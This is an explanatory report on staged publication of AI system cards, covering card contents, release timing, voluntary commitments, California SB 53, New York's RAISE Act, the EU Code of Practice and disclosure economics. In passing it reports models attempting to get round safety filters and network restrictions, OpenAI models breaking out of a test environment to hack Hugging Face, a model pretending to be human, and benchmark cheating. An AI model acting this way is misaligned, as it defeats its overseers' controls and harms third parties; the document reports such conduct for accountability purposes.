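# Staged disclosure of AI system cards and evaluation results

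## What a system card is and how its publication can be staged

A system card is a document in which an AI developer reports the tests it ran on an AI system, the risks it found, the safeguards it added and its reasons for releasing the system. Some developers call it a model card or a safety report. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all publish these documents, usually on or near the day a model becomes available.

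Staged disclosure means publishing evaluation results in two or more parts at different times. For example, a developer may publish some results on the day it releases a model and the rest days, weeks or months later. The timing matters because customers, journalists and officials form their view of a model in the first days after release, when they may have little information beyond the developer's own summary.

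### What a card contains

Recent system cards are long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, has more than 190 pages. Most of the material in such a document falls into five categories.

Capability tests measure what a model can do. Some cover ordinary work such as coding, mathematics and office tasks. Others cover dangerous abilities, mainly help with chemical or biological weapons, attacks on computer systems and the automation of AI research itself. The score depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to draw out the most a model can do, so a low score may only reflect a weak attempt by the testers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the company guarded against this by testing several snapshots of the model from different points in training, including versions not trained to refuse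 harmful requests. For many of the dangerous abilities, it reported the highest score from any snapshot.

Safeguard tests measure how well the protections work. Testers count how often the model refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. They also try jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat the protections. If the model can browse the web or operate a computer, testers plant hostile instructions in pages and files and record how often the model follows them.

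Alignment tests check whether the model, without being asked, deceives users, exceeds its permissions, or behaves differently when it recognises a test. The evidence comes from both artificial scenarios and real use. Anthropic monitored Opus 5 inside the company and caught the model making occasional attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to reach a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

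Developers run most of these tests on their own models, and external evaluators run the rest. The Opus 4.6 card includes results from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its American counterpart CAISI, and two independent groups, Apollo Research and Andon Labs.

The release decision comes last and connects the tests to the launch. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's testing teams wrote a report on the model's capabilities, and a separate internal team criticised it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's policy on catastrophic risk then chose the level of protection. The choice was close on automated AI research. The model had roughly reached the benchmark scores that Anthropic had set as the limit for easily ruling out the next risk level, so the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of its employees, which a table of scores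 alone would not have revealed.

System cards have no common format. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 cards from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. They counted 947 different section names, and information on usage alone appeared under 97 of them. Titles also vary. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) note in *Blueprints of Trust* that Google mostly publishes model cards, while Microsoft issues "Transparency Notes" with much the same function. Length varies too. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading Anthropic's.

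A document's title is therefore a poor guide to how much a developer has disclosed. A more useful distinction is between a launch summary, which contains the safety claims a developer publishes with its announcement, and a full report, which gives methods, results and limitations in enough detail for a reader to assess those claims. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra is a launch summary. It contains seven claims and a link to a full card with the same date.

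### Origins

Model cards preceded system cards. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) recommended that developers release each machine-learning model with a record of one or two pages. Its template was meant for narrow models, such as face detectors that failed more often on darker-skinned women, and asked for intended uses, test data and error rates for each group of people. In February 2022, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers at Meta, proposed "System Cards" that cover all the components of a product and how they interact. Meta published its first system card for the ranking of posts on Instagram. Its announcement, *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), noted two difficulties that affect when to publish, namely that AI systems keep changing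 after the card appears and that too much detail can help an attacker. OpenAI wrote a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2 the same year, and a footnote in its later *DALL·E 3 System Card* credited both model cards and system cards as inspiration. By March 2023, when OpenAI published its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) with a system card appended, the focus had shifted from error rates by group towards illicit advice, persuasive falsehoods and "risky emergent behaviors".

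### The release sequence

A model usually reaches the public in steps. The developer's own staff use it first, and then invited testers or selected customers get limited access. The developer may then release a preview, which it labels experimental, limited or early. At general availability, the developer declares that the model is a finished product open to its ordinary customers. Variants, such as smaller versions or new products built on the same model, come later. Developers sometimes skip or merge steps, and a preview can be open to everyone or to a few hundred people.

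DALL·E 2 went through most of the sequence in four months. OpenAI gave it to a limited number of trusted users in April 2022. In May, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), the company began adding up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. It opened a beta version in July.

Developers sometimes give others access to a model before testing is finished. OpenAI let vetted companies build commercial products with GPT-3, its 2020 language model, while outside scholars were still testing the model for bias. In a news article preserved by the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports on AI failures, OpenAI policy researcher Sandhini Agarwal acknowledged the overlap and said that "maybe that should change for future models."

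Later variants complicate the dates further. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, according to the card's change log. Anthropic covered Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in a single card, testing agentic safety on Mythos 5 and extending the findings to Fable 5.

"At release" can therefore mean any of several dates. A company that sees its preview as an extended trial will count from general availability. Someone who has used the preview for six weeks has reason to count from the day it opened. For risks that arise inside the company, such as a model damaging the developer's own systems, the first day of internal use is also a sensible starting point. The choice matters because promises and legal deadlines depend on words like "release" and "deploy".

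### Forms of staging

In the simplest form of staged publication, the developer publishes a summary with the launch announcement and the full report later, as Meta did with its model Muse Spark in 2026. Until the full report is out, readers have the conclusions but cannot examine the methods behind them.

A developer may also release a preview first and tie the card's publication to general availability. Google took this approach with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released to the public in March 2025 as an experimental model without a card. The card's due date then depends largely on how the developer labels the release, and a model that stays "experimental" for months can have many users before its card is due.

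Developers can also split the evidence between documents, publishing the main card at launch and external results or a separate risk report later. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, it said in the card that a report on the model's sabotage risk would follow "shortly after the launch", and it published that report on 10 February. The wait was short, but the missing report concerned the hardest judgement in the card. Anthropic had committed to writing such reports so that its compliance would not depend on subjective estimates of how well the model could do AI research. By July, the company had made this split its standard practice. It now publishes a system card with every model, explaining how the model changes the company's latest overall risk assessment, and a comprehensive Risk Report on a separate schedule. A new model can therefore launch without a new Risk Report,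 and readers who want the whole argument must combine two documents with different dates.

A developer can also publish a system card before most people have the model, which gives outside readers a chance to raise objections first. OpenAI published the *Sora 2 System Card* while access to the video generator was still by invitation, and the card presents the limited invitations as one of the company's safety measures.

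A developer can withhold some details until a particular event rather than a set date. Suppose a model finds an unknown flaw in a web browser during testing. If the developer describes the flaw in the system card, anyone can exploit it until the browser's maker fixes it. Software researchers have long handled such cases through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they tell the maker privately and withhold the details for a set time to allow for a fix. A developer can do the same by stating at launch how many flaws the model found and publishing the technical details after the flaws are fixed.

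Finally, a developer may publish a complete card and then revise it. Anthropic's change log for Opus 4.6 runs from 6 February to 6 March 2026. In that month the company corrected four benchmark scores, none by more than a quarter of a percentage point. It made most of these corrections because an improved detector had found answers that the model reached by cheating or in some other unintended way. It also changed a promise about sabotage reports from "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models", to match the wording of an earlier card. This narrowed the promise originally made in the Opus 4.6 card, and readers could notice because the log recorded the change. Such logs are far from universal, and Mamirov and colleagues describe versioning in AI documentation as "ad hoc or entirely absent".

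### The publication gap

The publication gap is the number of days from the first public access to a model to the publication of its full report. Its length depends heavily on which event counts as first public access. In an invented example, a developer gives a model to invited testers on 9 February 2026, opens a preview to anyone with an account on 2 March, declares general availability on 20 April and publishes the full report on 24 April. The gap is 74 days if counted from the invited testing, 53 days from the preview and 4 days from general availability.

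| Start of the clock | Date | Days until the full report |
|---|---|---|
| Invited testers | 9 February | 74 |
| Public preview | 2 March | 53 |
| General availability | 20 April | 4 |

The developer can truthfully announce that its report came out within a week of general availability, though a critic could correctly object that the public had already used the model for more than seven weeks without one. By the definition above, the gap is 53 days, because anyone could use the model from 2 March and had only the launch summary to rely on. If the report had appeared on 20 April, the day of general availability, the developer would have counted no delay, but the gap would still have been 49 days.

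The measure has two weaknesses. An invitation-only trial does not count as public access, but a waiting list that admits a thousand people a week, as DALL·E 2's did, has no obvious day on which access becomes public. The gap also covers only the full report, so a card published on launch day has a gap of zero even if the developer holds back a risk report or an external evaluation. Each late document therefore needs its own date beside the headline figure.

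### What staged disclosure is not

Staged disclosure concerns when a developer publishes documents about a model. It differs from staged release, which is about access to the model itself, as when OpenAI released progressively larger versions of its language model GPT-2 during 2019. The two often occur together, but a developer can do either without the other.

Redaction means removing passages from a document, typically to protect trade secrets or to avoid spreading dangerous instructions. A redacted report may appear on time and remain permanently incomplete, whereas staging implies that the missing part will be published later.

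A developer may also never publish a full report. While outsiders wait, they cannot tell this apart from a long delay unless the developer has given a date or a condition they can check, rather than just saying "coming soon".

People disagree about when developers should publish full evaluations. Some want them published at release, so that people can check the safety claims for a model as soon as they can use it. Others accept later publication for some evaluations, because some tests take longer than the launch schedule allows and some details are dangerous to publish until other parties have acted on them. A third group wants developers to show the full results to regulators and auditors first, and to the public afterwards.

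## What developers have promised and what the law requires at release

Most promises developers have made about system cards tie a report to a model's release but set no deadline. Later laws are stricter about the date but require far less than a full report. A developer can therefore publish most of its evidence weeks after launch and still meet every rule on timing.

### Voluntary commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House. They promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases", covering safety evaluations, limitations and the results of adversarial testing. The text sets no deadline, so a report published a month after launch still satisfies it. Companies could also leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. The commitments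 covered only models more powerful than "the current industry frontier". If that means the frontier of July 2023, nearly every major model since then is covered, but if the frontier moves, a developer can argue that only a model more powerful than any existing one needs a report.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised "public transparency" on how they assess and manage severe risks. A company may withhold information if revealing it would increase risk, or if the information is commercially sensitive and the harm from revealing it would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. In both cases, it should still share the details with trusted actors such as its home government. Each company had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025, but the commitments set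 no deadline for publishing a particular model's test results.

A safety framework is a company's own policy for testing and managing severe risks, and some frameworks contain more specific promises about publication. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework promised to publish test results and the reasons for release for "major deployments". It set no deadline, and OpenAI decides which deployments are major. Anthropic issues a system card with every new model but publishes its Risk Reports on a separate schedule. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that it aimed to inform government authorities if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and posed a serious risk that the company had not mitigated. A launch alone would not trigger this disclosure, and the aim does not extend to informing the public.

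California's legislature concluded in the opening findings of its 2025 act, SB 53, that reporting had to be mandatory. It credited the major developers with making published frameworks an industry best practice, but said that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the act in full.

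### California's transparency report

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which are developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Section 22757.12(c) of the state's Business and Professions Code, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with" deployment. This applies to every new frontier model and any older one that the developer has "substantially modified". The law has no grace period and no procedure for requesting one.

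For a smaller frontier developer, the report can be very short. It must contain seven things:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took under its framework. The other required disclosures do not include safety results. The developer can put all of this in a system card, which then counts as the report.

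"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes the control of its developer or user. This narrow definition excludes much of what fills a long system card, including error rates, bias, and most tests of whether a model refuses ordinary harmful requests. A large developer could postpone all of that material indefinitely without breaking the rule on transparency reports.

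#### "Deploy"

Deploying a model means making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Giving a third party access for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model does not count as deployment. The definition has no minimum number of users and no exemption for models labelled "preview" or "experimental".

In the invented example from the previous section, SB 53 would require the report by 2 March, when the public preview opened, not at general availability in April. If the invited "testers" were actually customers using the model for their own work, the report would be due on 9 February, the day they got access. The developer might argue that the whole preview was an evaluation because it collected feedback. That argument is plausible for two hundred invited specialists but weak for a preview open to anyone with an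 account, because most of those people are there to use the model. The statute does not settle intermediate cases, such as a waiting list that admits a thousand people a week.

Using a model inside the company does not count as deployment. A large developer must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

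#### "Substantially modified"

The statute doesn't define when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. Instead, a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides this. Developers therefore set the threshold themselves, although a large developer must follow its own framework or face a penalty. A company that updates a model every few weeks has an obvious reason to set a high threshold.

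A large developer that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The published framework may therefore be up to 30 days out of date when a model launches.

#### Redactions

A developer may redact information when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as the reason for redacting allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

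These provisions allow a developer to redact parts of a report but not to publish it late. A company that finds an unpatched flaw in a web browser could redact the technical details on public-safety grounds, but it would still have to publish the rest of the report at launch. The section does not require the company to restore the details once the browser's maker has fixed the flaw, so the redaction could be permanent. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the details would normally be published later.

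#### Penalties

A large developer that fails to publish a compliant document faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same limit applies if the developer makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable under the circumstances and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which does not apply to smaller developers.

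A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the lowest revenue that makes a developer "large", so the fine alone is unlikely to change a launch date. The statute also does not specify whether each day of delay counts as a separate violation. The penalty also covers a company's failure to follow its own framework, which may matter more because it makes voluntary promises enforceable. If a company's framework promises a full report within ten days of launch, the company is legally bound to publish one by then, so it is legally safer to leave the deadline out.

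### New York's RAISE Act

New York has adopted nearly the same rule, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the current text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. The governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment repealed and replaced the original text.

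The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's wording on transparency reports almost line for line. The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment. A smaller frontier developer must include the same seven items, and a large one must add the same four summaries. The redaction rules and the definitions of "deploy", "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" also match. A company that prepares a compliant report for California will have little to add for New York.

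New York's law differs from California's mainly in supervision. Both limit the penalty for a first violation to $1 million, but New York raises the limit to $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. The New York act rules out private lawsuits and leaves enforcement of the reporting duties to the attorney general. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with this office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, major owners and contact people, but not test results.

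The office can also write rules, and *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. It could plausibly use this power to specify what a summary must contain or set a deadline for the full report. California's act gives its Office of Emergency Services no comparable power over transparency reports.

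### The EU Code of Practice

The European approach starts with the regulator. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", broadly the most advanced models, and presumes that a model qualifies once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with those duties. Its safety and security chapter (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) sets the timetable for companies that sign. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, which left it subject to the act but not to the Code's timetable.

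Signatories must complete a full assessment of a model's systemic risks before placing the model on the market. They must write up the assessment in a Model Report and give the European Commission's AI Office access to the report "by the time they place a model on the market". Under the AI Act, a model is placed on the market when it is first supplied commercially for distribution or use in the EU, whether or not customers pay, so a free preview can count.

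The Model Report must contain much more detail than California's summaries. The developer must include every evaluation result relevant to systemic risk and explain how it ran and scored each test and how it elicited the model's capabilities. It must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can interpret the results themselves. It must also attach any available reports from external evaluators, subject to confidentiality. The AI Office receives all of this without redactions, except those that national security law requires.

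The Code also contains an explicit provision for staged reporting. A signatory may deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late if two conditions hold. The AI Office must consider the company to be acting in good faith, and the company must supply an interim report "without delay". The interim report has to contain:

- a detailed justification for why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including safety margins
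- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, including any influence from outside evaluators
- information on whether the model materially changes the wider risk landscape

The evaluation results, the samples and the external reports can follow within the 15 days. This resembles the split between a launch summary and a full report, except that the interim report must contain the company's whole argument as well as its conclusions. The delay applies only to delivering the report, and the company must finish the risk assessment before the model goes on the market.

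The Code also requires companies to update their reports promptly. If a company's reasons for considering a model acceptable no longer hold, it must revise the report within a reasonable time and give the AI Office access within five business days of approving the revision. If they no longer hold because the company deliberately changed the model, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before the changed version goes on the market. For its most capable models, it must also provide an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update must include a change log. The Code is more precise about when a new assessment is needed than California's "substantially modified", because it gives examples of what should trigger one, such as further training, new tools or a near miss.

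The Code entitles the public to much less information than the regulator. Signatories publish a summarised version of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level, and the company may remove commercially sensitive details and anything whose publication would weaken the safeguards. A model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed needs no public summary. The Code sets no date for publication. It requires more disclosure to regulators than California does, but less to the public.

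### A two-page summary and 150 pages three weeks later

Suppose a developer releases a new model to the public with a two-page safety summary and publishes a 150-page report three weeks later. The developer meets California's definition of a large developer, has signed the EU Code, and offers the model in Europe from the first day.

The White House and Seoul commitments give little ground for complaint, because the developer has published a report on a significant release and neither text sets a deadline. A critic could argue that a report "for" a release should accompany it, but the developer could fairly answer that the signatories could have made simultaneous publication an explicit requirement and did not.

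Under SB 53, whether the developer complies depends on what the two-page summary contains. The model is open to everyone, so the developer has deployed it and the transparency report is due on the first Monday. The summary probably complies if it gives the seven basic facts, names the catastrophic risks the company assessed, reports the result for each, describes the role of outside evaluators and lists the other steps taken under the framework. The 150 pages would then be a voluntary addition. If the summary states only that the model passed extensive safety testing, it omits most of what the law requires, and the later report would supply the missing information after the deadline. The attorney general might treat the breach as less severe because the developer corrected it within three weeks.

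Between these two cases, compliance depends largely on what counts as a "summary". The statute requires summaries of the assessments and their results but sets no minimum length or level of detail. A developer might write that the model "remained below our threshold for biological risk". That is a result in some sense, but it omits the score, the threshold and how hard the testers tried, so a reader cannot tell whether the model passed easily or narrowly. The statute does not clearly require those details. By the definitions used here, SB 53 requires something close to a launch summary on the day of release and never requires a full report.

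A large developer must summarise the assessments it conducted under its framework, but some tests may be unfinished at launch. If the framework requires a test before deployment and the company has not run it, the company has broken its framework, regardless of what its summary says. If the framework allows testing to continue after launch, the company can comply by summarising the tests it has finished. The framework's rules on when to test therefore help determine what the public learns at launch.

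If the model were an upgrade of an existing one and did not count as "substantially modified" under the developer's own criteria, California would not require a new report, and even the two pages would be voluntary.

In Europe, the two-page summary matters less than what the company has sent the AI Office. The company must submit the complete Model Report by the first Monday, or an interim report by then and the complete one within 15 business days. If there are no public holidays, that period ends on the third Monday after launch, the day the 150 pages come out. The company would meet the deadline on its last day, provided that the office accepted that it was acting in good faith and the 150 pages contained everything the Code requires, including the samples. The two-page summary could hardly serve as the interim report, because a detailed justification with safety margins would be difficult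 to fit, but it might well satisfy the Code's requirement for a public summary.

| Regime | What is due at launch | Can the 150 pages come three weeks later? |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | A report on each significant release, with no deadline | Yes |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Public transparency about risk management, with no deadline for each model | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Seven basic facts and four summaries, published online | Yes, if the two pages contain them |
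| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same as California | Yes, on the same condition |
| EU Code of Practice | A complete or interim Model Report for the AI Office | For the office, only after an interim report; for the public, there is no deadline |

### Enforcement so far

A court could settle what counts as a summary, but as of mid-November 2026 there appears to have been no public enforcement action over a late or missing report. The closest cases concern a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face.

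California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September. It was part of an investigation into incidents involving the company's models, and the state was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The Los Angeles Times reported claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). As publicly described, the case concerns how OpenAI tested its models, not when it published its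 results.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI could still affect launch summaries because it also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). A general law against fraudulent business practices does not depend on SB 53's definitions of "deploy" or "large frontier developer". If the state wins on the deception claim, a developer of any size would have reason to check a reassuring two-page summary against the unpublished evidence before releasing the summary.

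The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, has made an accusation closer to the reporting rules. In September it alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The group cannot sue for the penalty itself, so it can only publish its complaint and hope that the attorney general takes it up.

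Outsiders also can't easily tell when a summary omits something, because they don't know which assessments the company carried out. Employees who work on these risks often do know, and SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against them for reporting a violation to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe it took place.

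## The case for publishing the full evaluations at release

No law yet requires developers to publish a full report on the day they release a model, so people who want one have to argue for it on its merits. They say developers should delay a model's release until its report is ready.

### The critics and their demands

Much of the public argument has been about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released to the public in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing its card. Kevin Bankston advises the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, on AI governance. He told Fortune that companies unable to keep their own reporting promises are "clearly releasing models too quickly in their competitive rush" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, said in the same article that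 nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later.

The newsletter Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". It argued that without a card, outsiders had no idea whether Google had done any safety testing on the model.

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can access a model, and to publish safety reports on a set timeline for every release. They also asked it to say which government agencies and other outside parties tested each released model, and when. One signatory, Lord Browne of Ladyton, warned of "a dangerous race to deploy increasingly powerful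 AI without proper safeguards".

These demands differ in strength. Bankston and Wachter imply that a company should delay releasing a model until its report is ready. The lawmakers' "set timeline" could allow a report a week after launch. Under their definition of deployment, however, a company could not postpone the deadline by calling the model a preview.

Some critics of late disclosure complain that companies broke their promises. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that Google called this charge "inaccurate". A company can always dispute the charge because the White House and Seoul commitments set no deadline. The four main arguments for delaying a model's release until its full evaluations are ready to publish don't depend on any promise.

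### Users and customers decide at launch

A business that adopts a new model soon writes software around it and signs contracts that depend on it. If a report published a month later shows that the model often obeys hostile instructions hidden in web pages, the business must accept the risk or redo the work. Individuals commit even faster. One reader commented under Transformer's article that they had used Gemini 2.5 Pro heavily for a week and now had to work out whether they could ethically continue.

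The best reply to this argument is that customers who need the evidence can wait for it. A hospital can refuse to adopt a model until it has seen the test results, while people who only want help with a cover letter can start at once. Few customers would read a 190-page card. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also tighten safeguards or withdraw the model after launch more easily than a carmaker can recall a car.

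This works fairly well for problems that affect only the customer, if the developer has said when the report will appear. The point about readership is weaker, because most people learn what a card contains from the few who read it. Mowshowitz, for example, starts his reviews of new models with the card when there is one.

The reply that cautious users can wait is much weaker for people who never chose to use the model. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, a hospital's decision to wait protects nobody outside the hospital. The publication Transformer raised this risk with Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their own models were close to being able to help with such weapons, and Google was advertising a model that supposedly outperformed theirs but had published nothing about this risk.

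A developer also can't withdraw a model after releasing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone can download them and run their own copy. If a worrying evaluation report comes out three weeks later, people who downloaded the weights will still have them. The case for delaying release until the full evaluations are ready to publish is therefore strongest for models with open weights.

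### Attention and leverage fall afterwards

Critics can ask a company to delay a launch, but after the launch they have to ask it to withdraw a product that customers already rely on, and the company would lose far more by agreeing. Outsiders have few ways to apply pressure other than publicity. Transformer argued that when companies regulate themselves, "transparency is the only way to enforce best practices". Bad publicity probably hurts a company most when it is trying to attract attention to a new product.

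Defenders of later publication can answer that both the delay and the late report get news coverage. The Gemini 2.5 Pro case partly supports this. Fortune covered the missing card in April 2025, again when the card appeared, and again in August, when it reported on the lawmakers' letter. By then Google had published a longer report.

However, that coverage was mostly about how late and thin the documents were, with little on how the model behaved. In their letter, the lawmakers made demands about Google's future conduct but did not ask it to withdraw the model. This is consistent with critics having lost leverage because the model was already in wide use, though one case can't establish the pattern. A less prominent company might not have received a letter.

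### A release decision implies that the evidence exists

A company that judges a model safe enough to release must have based that judgement on evidence, such as the report that Anthropic's testing teams wrote on Opus 4.6. Critics say that outsiders should see the same evidence on the day of release, and that a company that doesn't have the evidence yet shouldn't release the model.

When Google's six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared without key test results, Bankston described two possible explanations. Google may have released the model before finishing its safety tests and still not finished them, which would be a failure of testing. Or it may have finished the tests but adopted a policy of withholding results until the model reached all its users, which would be a decision to leave early users uninformed.

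Google's statements pointed towards the second. It told Fortune that it had carried out its pre-release testing. According to a timeline by PauseAI, the campaign group that published the lawmakers' letter, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no card because the company considered the release "experimental".

Mowshowitz has proposed a stricter standard for unfinished work. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 suggested that the model pretended to be human and gave overconfident answers more often than its predecessor. OpenAI thought false positives might explain the increase and said it would investigate. Mowshowitz replied that a developer without time to investigate such flaws has to "assume the worst case until you have that time". He was criticising the card for being thin, but the same rule could apply to deferred tests. A developer that followed it would launch with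 safeguards strong enough for a model that had failed every unfinished test, which would remove much of the advantage of launching early.

One reply is that evidence can be good enough for a decision without being ready to publish. Internal documents may mix test results with customers' data, security weaknesses and instructions that would help an attacker. Someone has to remove that material, check the figures and agree the wording with external evaluators, which is substantial work for a 190-page report.

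Developers can plan for the work of preparing the report, since they choose the launch date. The report does not have to be perfect, because a developer can correct small errors later in a public change log, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6. Preparing the report can justify a delay of days or perhaps weeks, and a company could usually allow for that by launching slightly later.

A more serious objection is that the rule could backfire. If a developer can't release a model until its report is ready, the quickest way to launch is to run fewer tests and write less about them. The critics quoted by Fortune complained about the brevity of Meta's card for Llama 4 rather than its timing. OpenAI announced that it would publish no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". A rule on timing would therefore need to specify what the report must contain and which models need one.

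### The developer chooses what to show first

A developer that publishes its evidence in stages decides which part people see while they are forming their view of the model. Google's announcement of Gemini 2.5 Pro described the model's capabilities at length and, as Transformer pointed out, never used the word "safety". A company can benefit from this without lying, by publishing the flattering results at release and the awkward ones a month later.

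One reply from economics is that no rule is needed to make developers publish poor results. Sensible buyers know that sellers prefer to share good news, so they should treat missing information as a bad sign. If they do, a developer gains nothing by withholding poor results. Economists have found that this reasoning holds only under demanding conditions.

#### Why silence can reveal a bad result

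Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) established the basic result. The reasoning also applies to a developer with a safety test.

Suppose the test scores a model's safety from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest and every score is equally likely. The developer can publish the score or stay silent, but can't falsify it. Publishing costs nothing. The audience knows that the developer has a score, and if the developer stays silent, it assumes the model is as safe as the average model whose developer stays silent.

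If every developer stayed silent, the audience would assume a quality of 0.5. A developer with a result of 0.8 would then do better by publishing, as would every other developer above 0.5. Once they have published, the remaining developers have results between 0 and 0.5, so the audience lowers its estimate for them to 0.25. Everyone above 0.25 then wants to publish, which lowers the estimate to 0.125. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible result has nothing to gain from publishing. The audience therefore takes silence to mean the worst result, and practically every developer publishes.

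#### When the audience doesn't know whether results exist

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) dropped the assumption that the audience knows whether a silent party has any information. If the audience can't tell, a developer that withholds a poor result can pass for one that never ran the test.

The developer has a result with probability p. With probability 1 − p it has none, and it cannot prove this. The developer publishes any result above some threshold t and withholds anything below it. If a developer whose result is exactly t publishes, the audience values its model at t. If it stays silent, the audience gives its model the average value for silent developers. These two values must be equal at the threshold, which determines t.

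The silent developers come from two groups. Those without a result make up a share of 1 − p of all developers, and their average quality is 0.5. Those hiding a result below t make up a share of p × t, and their average quality is t/2. The threshold is therefore the weighted average of the two groups:

t = [(1 − p) × 0.5 + (p × t) × (t/2)] ÷ [(1 − p) + (p × t)]

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is:

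t = √(1 − p) ÷ [1 + √(1 − p)]

If p is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.41, and the developer withholds any result below it. If p is 0.9, the threshold falls to about 0.24.

| Probability that results exist (p) | The developer withholds results below | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

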